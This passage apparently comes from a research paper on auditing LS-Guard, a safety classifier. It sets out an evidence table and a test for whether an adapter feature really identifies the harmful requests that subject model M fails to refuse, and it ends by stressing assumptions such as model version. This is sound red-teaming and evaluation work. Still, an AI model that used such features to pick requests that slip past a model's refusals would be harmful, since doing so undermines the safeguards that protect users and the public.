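| Another model's adapter does not give the same gain | "an adapter that fits M's replies" |
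| A probe finds M's weak requests from the request alone and beats its controls | "M's weak requests are decodable from this adapter" |
| Changing the probe's direction changes decisions on those requests, while random directions do not | "this direction affects decisions on M's weak requests" |
| All of the above, little general harm in the adapter, and correct predictions of new failures | "a feature of M's vulnerability" |

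By this standard, Liang and Liao support the first description but only part of the second, because they don't report results for different seeds or for a baseline of equal size.

The final step is to test the feature outside the classifier. The auditor uses the feature to select new harmful requests and compares them with a second set, matched in topic and severity, that the feature does not select. If M answers the selected requests more often than the unselected ones, and the other subject models show a smaller difference or none, this would be direct evidence that the feature concerns M and not just the classifier's training data.

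Any such label should come with its assumptions, as *Position* (2026) proposes for causal claims in interpretability generally. For LS-Guard, these would include the version of M, the source of the requests, and who judged the replies. The label "a feature of M's vulnerability" may stop being true when M's developer updates M, even if the classifier hasn't changed.
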